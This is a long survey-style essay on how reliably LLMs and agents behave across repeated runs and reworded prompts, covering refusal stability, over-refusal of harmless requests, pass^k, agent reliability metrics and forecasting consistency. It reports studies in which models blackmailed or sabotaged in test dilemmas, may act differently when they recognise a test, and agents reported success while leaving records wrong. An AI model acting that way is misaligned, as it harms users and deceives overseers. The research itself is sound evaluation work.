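| Model | Mixed, all 20 runs | Mixed, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Mixed, 5 runs at temperature 1 | Average index | Responses that were refusals |
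|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests therefore received different decisions across the 20 runs. Between 5% and 12% did so even at temperature zero, where rounding can still change a response. Part of the difference between these ranges comes from the larger number of runs in the first. In the two five-run columns, which are a fairer comparison, the average rises from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1.

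Much of the serious instability came from requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 in this category, with an average index of 0.568. About 100 of the 112 were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. There may be reasonable doubt about whether quoting a copyrighted passage does any harm, so the overall figures don't show how often these models respond inconsistently to dangerous requests.

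Larsen also measured how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of all 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels matched 92.5% of the time. This is a useful check on a benchmark's labels, but the majority is a poor standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, a single run that ends in refusal matches the majority but doesn't reveal the 5% chance of compliance.

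The study included no frontier models, the most capable ones available. Those models have had different safety training, so their rates could be much lower, but we can't estimate how much lower from these results.

### Grading errors and the definition of failure

Some of the changes Larsen counted came from the grader. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, yet the grader gave mixed labels to nine of them (5.8%). If the grader was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81 requests with mixed labels at that temperature. Llama gave identical responses to 643 requests, and the grader gave mixed labels to only one of them, so changes in Llama's responses probably caused most of its 5.1% rate of mixed labels.

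The average share of mixed requests across 20 runs also depends on how partial help is counted. It is 24.9% when partial help has its own label, 11.4% when it counts as refusal, and 17.8% when it counts as compliance. So in more than half of the mixed cases, the model never switched between full compliance and a safer response. Either it refused on some runs and gave partial help on others, or the grader applied those two labels inconsistently.

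*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the definition of failure. Two models answered each of 90 safety prompts 100 times at temperature zero. Each row of the table expands the definition of failure to include another kind of response.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
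|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also, no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also, garbled text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Under the second definition, a response fails if it offers a safe alternative to a harmful request without clearly refusing. The same response could pass OpenAI's safety benchmarks, which check whether it contains disallowed content.

On a shorter test with three runs per prompt, the two models had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs hid a 2.5-fold difference in failures, about 19,500 per 100,000 requests for one model and 7,800 for the other. But more runs make an average more precise without systematically lowering it. On the short test's scale, Gemma's responses in the long test would score about 0.88. That is too far below its 0.978 on the short test to be chance, so the two tests probably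 also differed in grading or setup.

The figures per 100,000 also apply only to traffic that resembles the 90 prompts. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own benchmarks, which it built around cases that earlier models handled badly. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ran a pilot to get closer to rates in actual use, estimating how often safety-relevant behavior occurred in a sample of conversations resembling ordinary traffic.

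Running the same request many times can reveal rare model failures, but it also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses has a 63% chance of flagging a perfectly safe model at least once in 100 runs. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a grader that looked for refusal phrases reported at least one failure for all 50 requests after 100 runs each, while a manual check put the share of requests with a failure at about 42%.

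### Harmless requests refused in one wording

Models also refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a stuck computer program. If a model answers one wording of such a request and refuses another, the user learns little about what is allowed. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan built ParaGuard to measure this inconsistency in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025). They took 2,000 requests from three collections of harmless but risky-looking prompts and had five paraphrases written for each. After filtering, the set contained roughly 10,000 prompts.

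Like average accuracy, the refusal rate can't show this kind of inconsistency. Suppose a test has 2,000 requests in six wordings each. A model that refuses 4.2% of the prompts might refuse every wording of about 83 requests, or only one wording each of about 500.

Anonto and colleagues measured the inconsistency indirectly. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They scored each pair on how differently the model represented the words (40% of the score), how differently it predicted them (10%), and how much more predictable one text was than the other (50%). They called a refusal severely confused if its average score was at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

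That hundredfold difference depends heavily on the cutoff. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. Relative to the reported spread, the cutoff of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's, so a modest difference in scores becomes an enormous difference in rates.

The score is also a doubtful measure of contradiction. It rises as the accepted and refused prompts become less alike to the model, although refusing one of two nearly identical prompts is the clearer contradiction. The share of severely confused refusals was highest, at 64%, among prompts that shared many words with the original but differed from it in meaning, though that group contained only about 14 refusals. Each request has at most six wordings, so the five accepted neighbors must include a wording of a different request unless the model accepted all the other wordings.

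A simpler measure would be the share of requests for which the model accepts some wordings and refuses others, after people have confirmed that the wordings are harmless and equivalent. ParaGuard's filters established neither, because they allowed fairly loose similarity between paraphrases and kept prompts that automatic safety checks placed in the middle of the risk scale. The refusal labels were based on phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which also occur in helpful answers.

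### Why stability is not safety

A model has a stability index of 1 if it complies with every harmful request or if it refuses every request of any kind. In Larsen's results, Qwen 3 refused the most but tied for the lowest average index, while Gemma refused the least and had the highest. Decisions were least stable at temperature 1, where full compliance was also lowest, possibly because the responses were less coherent.

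If a test used only harmful requests, a model that always complies would fail, but one that always refuses would get a perfect score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 2026) therefore also test harmless requests on the same themes and report the "harm gap", the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The table gives their results for three small models, with the two extreme cases added.

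| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always complies | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 points |

Tülu refused slightly more harmful requests than Llama did, but it also refused more harmless ones, so the gap between its two refusal rates was smaller. That gap doesn't measure stability, so evaluators also need to run both the harmful and the harmless requests repeatedly.

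Developers of frontier models now report both kinds of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Reporting only one of these results would have made the model look better or worse than it was.

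### From new wordings to new situations

A model could refuse a harmful request in every wording and still behave badly in a situation the test did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

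| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

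The models in the last two rows did equally well on these tests but differed in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained to give advice did better, although its training text looked much less like the tests. The researchers think training on advice worked because it taught both good actions and the reasons for them.

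Rewording the test dilemmas would probably not have revealed the difference. A model trained on thousands of similar dilemmas is likely to recognize a paraphrase of one and respond as it was trained to. Its answers could be very consistent across wordings even if its behavior elsewhere had barely changed. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

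Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one sabotage scenario when the researchers changed the AI's name from Claude to something else, although the name should not affect whether sabotage is acceptable. They suggest that the model's safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude, and that under other names it behaved like the AIs in stories from its training data. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories resembled the tests.

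Evaluators therefore need to keep whole types of situation out of training, as well as particular wordings. In one set of GPT-6 Astra's refusal tests, half the prompts came from a program that had supplied no training data. This is better evidence than a test built entirely from sources used in training, though it covers only the kinds of request that program produces. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, but they do not rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested. A model that can recognize a test may also behave differently outside it.

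## Repeated runs and reworded instructions in AI agents

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a database search or a refund. The surrounding program, the scaffold, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Each action therefore becomes part of the input to all later ones, and a small early difference can grow into a large one. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all the steps of a 20-step task right about 82% of the time, though it may notice and correct some mistakes.

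Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in real software. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents went on to try different solutions. Even averaged over the 500 tasks, the best and worst of ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

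Scores on a single task can vary far more. In one example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such swings to early choices, such as which application to open first. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads an instruction may act on the misreading at every later step, so a change in wording can have the same effect.

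An agent's failures can also have direct effects, such as a refund for the wrong order, whereas a wrong answer to a question has no effect until somebody acts on it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking, and checked the records afterward. On average across 14 models, in about one in ten failed runs the main fault was a change that left the records wrong, sometimes while the agent reported success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that the definition of failure must also cover unacceptable conduct, such as unauthorized actions, even when the final output is correct.

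### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. The similarly named pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the agent to succeed the first time.

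If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The benchmark score is the average over tasks. The order of these steps matters because two agents with the same average success can have very different pass^k, as this invented example shows.

| | Agent A: every task succeeds 90% of the time | Agent B: nine tasks in ten always succeed, one always fails |
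|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Retrying would almost always work for agent A if someone could tell which attempts had failed and undo their effects, but it would never help agent B.

Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Their estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

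pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If six of ten runs succeed, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 33%. Squaring the observed 60% success rate would give 36%, but that method gives slightly high estimates on average.

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays a customer, and the agent has to ask questions to learn the customer's goal and details. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

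The simulated customer in τ-bench words its messages differently in each run, so pass^k combines chance variation in the agent with its sensitivity to what the customer writes. An agent can also pass despite breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues give the example of processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the store's policy requires.

Newer models show the same gap on harder tests. The table covers Li and colleagues' business tasks, *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step work in real products, and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit.

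| Model | Test | Runs per task | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Business tasks | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | Business tasks | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | E-Bench | 3 | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | AeroCopilotBench | 3 | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | AeroCopilotBench | 3 | 59.4% | 42.5% |

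On the business tasks, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points in average success and by 30 points in tasks completed all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so for most of them its problem was repeating a success. The cockpit test found a similar pattern in single steps. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps that the model left out in a failed run were steps it had carried out in another run of the same task.

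### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k covers only repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions of agent reliability, with twelve measures, from a survey of how fields such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems.

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
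| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats and tool interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times in the original wording, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It also received five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate hurried users, with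 typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

In separate runs, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls, or changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score reflects both by averaging the squared gap between confidence and result, so at 80% confidence, a failure adds 0.64 to the total being averaged and a success adds 0.04.

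Two of the consistency measures compare the agent's actions across runs, one by type and the other by order. Suppose the agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in another. The types of action match perfectly, but turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the four actions, so the order scores 0.5. The agents in the study usually chose similar types of action but varied the order. That variation matters to an auditor who has to check how an agent reached a result, even if the result is always right.

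### Small gains over two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while the overall reliability score improved only a little. Calibration improved noticeably, meaning that newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, stagnated or got worse for newer models. Larger models and reasoning models were more reliable on average, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

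Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but results varied much more when the instructions were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

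The fault test may have been too easy to support much of this contrast. In the paper's pseudocode, 20% of tool calls develop a fault, but the test program then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the program ran as printed, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent. Even if every error ruined the task, an agent making ten calls would lose only about a fifth of its successes. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, by contrast, about 80% of failures on average came from agents that did not recover from tool errors, failed lookups or unmet conditions for an action.

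The paper describes a filter for very short paraphrases but no separate check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. One of its sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase of it mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Paraphrases like this would make agents look more robust, though any that lost a detail would have the opposite effect.

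### What the formulas reward

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately to measure consistency separately from ability. But a model too weak to complete any task therefore gets a perfect score, which could help explain why some small models look so consistent. The researchers think low accuracy is why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks. Temperature may also have contributed, since the reasoning models ran at their default settings while the others ran at zero.

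The measure also depends partly on accuracy. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on average, its outcome consistency can't be below (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, however its failures are distributed. An agent that succeeds half the time can score anywhere from 0 to 1. More accurate agents will therefore tend to look more consistent, partly because of how the measure is calculated.

Five runs also make the score too high on average. If every task were a coin toss, the true score would be 0. The table shows what five runs would give in that case.

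| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 6.25% | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 31.25% | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 62.5% | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.2. In general, if the true value is C and there are K runs, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K. Solving for C gives a correction, which for five runs is (5 × score − 1)/4. It turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.6 into 0.5. The correction doesn't change the order of agents that all had five runs, but the published formula shrinks the differences between them by a fifth. The correction also matters when comparing studies with different numbers of runs. Readers found a separate mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper, so outcome consistency figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

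The robustness formula divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. Like any comparison of average accuracy, it misses gains and losses that cancel out. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting accuracy. A loss of ten points gives 0.88 for an agent that starts at 80% and 0.5 for one that starts at 20%. Because of the cap, chance can lower the score of an agent unaffected by wording but can't raise it above 1.

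The study's runs provide enough data for a measure that counts changes in both directions. One could calculate the disagreement between original and paraphrased runs of the same task, then subtract the baseline disagreement among the five runs of the original wording.

### Keeping safety out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score:

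safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

GPT-4o rates severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes the worst kind of harm in the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

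The same argument applies, less strongly, to the other dimensions. Excellent calibration doesn't help a customer whose refund depends on how they phrase the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the same measures but does not combine them. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, despite the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the cockpit results confirm.

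Other studies give the objection some support. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of faults, running each three times. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved in some runs but not all from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model therefore mainly made success more dependable. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, applied several of the reliability measures to five versions of a coding agent that reproduces the results of scientific papers. The most accurate version was also the most consistent, although a 93% average success rate left little room for inconsistency. Capability helps with repeated success, but it helped much less with self-knowledge. These agents reported an average confidence of only 32%, and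 their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing.

The appendix also considers the objection that more consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use, and an agent that tries different approaches may cope better with obstacles. The researchers reply that users can leave out or reweight measures that conflict with their purpose. That is reasonable for someone choosing an agent for one job, but it weakens any single ranking of agents by overall reliability.

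They also acknowledge that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and that a model grader judged safety. They warn that using temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. For example, one coding model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at zero.

### Varied actions as a warning of failure

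An operator usually can't immediately check whether an agent's result is right, but can run the task several times and see whether the agent acts the same way. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether varying actions are associated with wrong answers. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They could search for documents, retrieve one or give a final answer. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Depending on the model, the ten runs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question.

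The table compares questions where a model used at most two sequences with questions where it used four or more. The last two columns adjust for question difficulty.

| Model | Correct, at most 2 sequences | Correct, 4 or more | Gap | Gap on easy questions | Correlation after adjusting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 points | 16.5 points | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 points | 6.8 points | −0.16 |
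| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 points | −0.5 points | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 points | 11.2 points | −0.16 |

The unadjusted gaps are large, but hard questions can cause both varied actions and wrong answers. Mehta measured difficulty by how often the four models together got a question right. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta found a substantial link between varied actions and wrong answers only for Gemini. The link was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude, which left little variation to study because it answered most questions correctly and consistently. The adjustment may remove too much of the link, because the difficulty measure includes each model's own results.

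Questions that took more steps produced more distinct sequences of actions, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 depending on the model. Part of this is unavoidable, since a run of ten actions has more places to differ than a run of three. A task can therefore look risky by a count of distinct sequences merely because it is long.

How early the runs diverged also varied by model. Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama got 71.7% right when its runs diverged early and 85.8% when they diverged later. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the rest of the run, though the study did not change any searches to test this.

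Steady behavior was a poor sign of success on the hardest questions. In 61 cases, a model used at most two sequences on a hard question, and the grading program marked its usual answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those marks were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". In the rest, the agent followed much the same path in all ten runs to a wrong answer.

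## What agreement between answers says about correctness

If a question has one right answer and a model gives different answers to two equivalent wordings, at least one answer is wrong, and an evaluator can tell this without knowing the right answer. If the answers match, they may both be right or both be wrong. An evaluator can therefore use disagreement to set a minimum for the model's error rate, but even frequent agreement doesn't rule out a high error rate.

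The minimum is easy to derive. Take N pairs of answers, and let D be the share of pairs that disagree. Each disagreeing pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least DN of the 2N answers are wrong:

error rate ≥ DN / 2N = D/2

If 20% of pairs of answers to the same question disagree, at least 10% of the answers are wrong. The error rate is exactly 10% if every disagreeing pair contains one right answer and both answers in every agreeing pair are right. It is 100% if the agreeing pairs share a wrong answer and the disagreeing pairs contain two different wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, one answer in each disagreeing pair must be right, so the error rate is at most 90%, or 1 − D/2, where D is the share of pairs that disagree. If no pairs disagree, the error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%.

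With more than two wordings, evaluators can often establish a higher minimum number of errors. Only one answer to each question can be right, so the model makes the fewest errors if its most common answer is right and all its others are wrong. The table applies both methods to the earlier grid of ten questions in five wordings, where the model got question 10 wrong every time.

| | Five different wrong answers to question 10 | The same wrong answer five times |
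|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers that disagree | 27% | 17% |
| Minimum error rate, from pairs | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Minimum error rate, from most common answers | 18% | 10% |
| Actual error rate | 20% | 20% |

The model is wrong equally often in both columns, but when it repeats the same wrong answer, comparing its answers reveals fewer of its errors. In practice, the gap between the error rate implied by disagreement and the actual error rate can be much larger. In Faghih and colleagues' study, Llama-3 8B's answers to MATH-500 problems differed in about 45% of pairs, which implies an error rate of at least 22.5%. The actual rate was about 73%.

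The minimum error rate implied by disagreement holds even when answers change by chance, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. It doesn't hold if a paraphrase changed the question, if the question has several right answers, or if the grading program treats 0.25 and 1/4 as different.

### Checking answers that nobody can mark

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this reasoning to tasks where people can't mark the answers, either because the model outperforms them or because the outcome is still unknown. The tester finds a rule that the right answers must obey, then looks for answers that break it. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

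The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who should win, provided castling is impossible. Yet the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur who can't judge the original position can still see that these two estimates conflict.

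They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events. The table shows how often the forecasts broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) over time do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
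| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The stronger model did much better on the simple rules but only a little better on Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. When GPT-4 was prompted to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose to 17.3%. Fixing one kind of inconsistency didn't fix the others.

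### Forecasts that contradict each other

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. Only one can win, so the true chances add up to at most 100%. The forecasts add up to 120%, so at least one of them is too high by 10 points or more.

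A trader could make a guaranteed profit from this contradiction. If the forecaster will buy tickets at prices that match its forecasts, the trader can sell it two for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the first party wins and the other paying a dollar if the second does. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee this way in a more elaborate market. They count a violation when the contradiction is at least as bad as forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite. By this standard, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke the rule about opposites in 58% of tests built from prediction-market questions, and the paraphrase rule in 56%.

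Newer models still contradict themselves when they answer related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.1, with web search, to forecast events and their opposites. The sum of the two forecasts typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (the average squared gap was 0.047). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) instead found that most models were highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. This is probably because a model can easily make its numbers add up when it sees all the outcomes together.

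### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across versions of eight models. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. The table gives the correlation between forecast error and inconsistency, as measured by the trader's guaranteed profit, for some of the rules. A high correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

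| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on the chance of "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on the chance of "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

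The conditional rule in the first row was a good guide to accuracy on both sets. The paraphrase rule, which is closest to the wording tests in earlier sections, was a moderate guide on one set and nearly useless on the other.

One possible reason is that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, including those on paraphrases and opposites. It breaks the conditional rule, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A forecaster needs coherent estimates for several quantities to satisfy the conditional rule, so it probably has to understand the events better.

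The correlations also partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. MMLU does not test forecasting, yet error on it had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecast error on the two sets, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules. The highest figures are also the largest of many correlations, calculated over a small number of forecasters, so some of them are probably high by luck.

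Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. They asked the model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit a consistency rule. The forecasts became more consistent under that rule, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did their consistency under other rules.

A contradiction between answers doesn't show how to correct them. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, so the 40% is too low, the 50% is too high, or both. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but it makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right.

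Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. On questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real events, the revised forecasts had a 9.3% lower Brier score (a measure of forecast error) and 82% to 90% less inconsistency. Without access to the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Another method, which used a language model without this training, removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The gain in accuracy thus came largely from weighing the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts, since forecasts could become more consistent and less accurate.

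### Agreement as a sign of confidence

An evaluator can also ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. This can work if the answers agree when the model has learned the relevant fact and vary when it has not.

The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers. As *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the procedure, the evaluator samples several answers and groups those that entail each other, so that "Showtime" and "It aired on Showtime" count as the same answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

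semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Suppose that of five sampled answers about *Homeland*, three mean Showtime, one means HBO and one means Fox. The entropy is 0.95 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if all five meant the same thing and 1.61 if each meant something different.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind such methods on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database queries. They drew 30 outputs for each item at a range of temperatures and measured how many words the outputs shared. On all eight datasets, correct outputs were more similar to the other outputs than incorrect ones.

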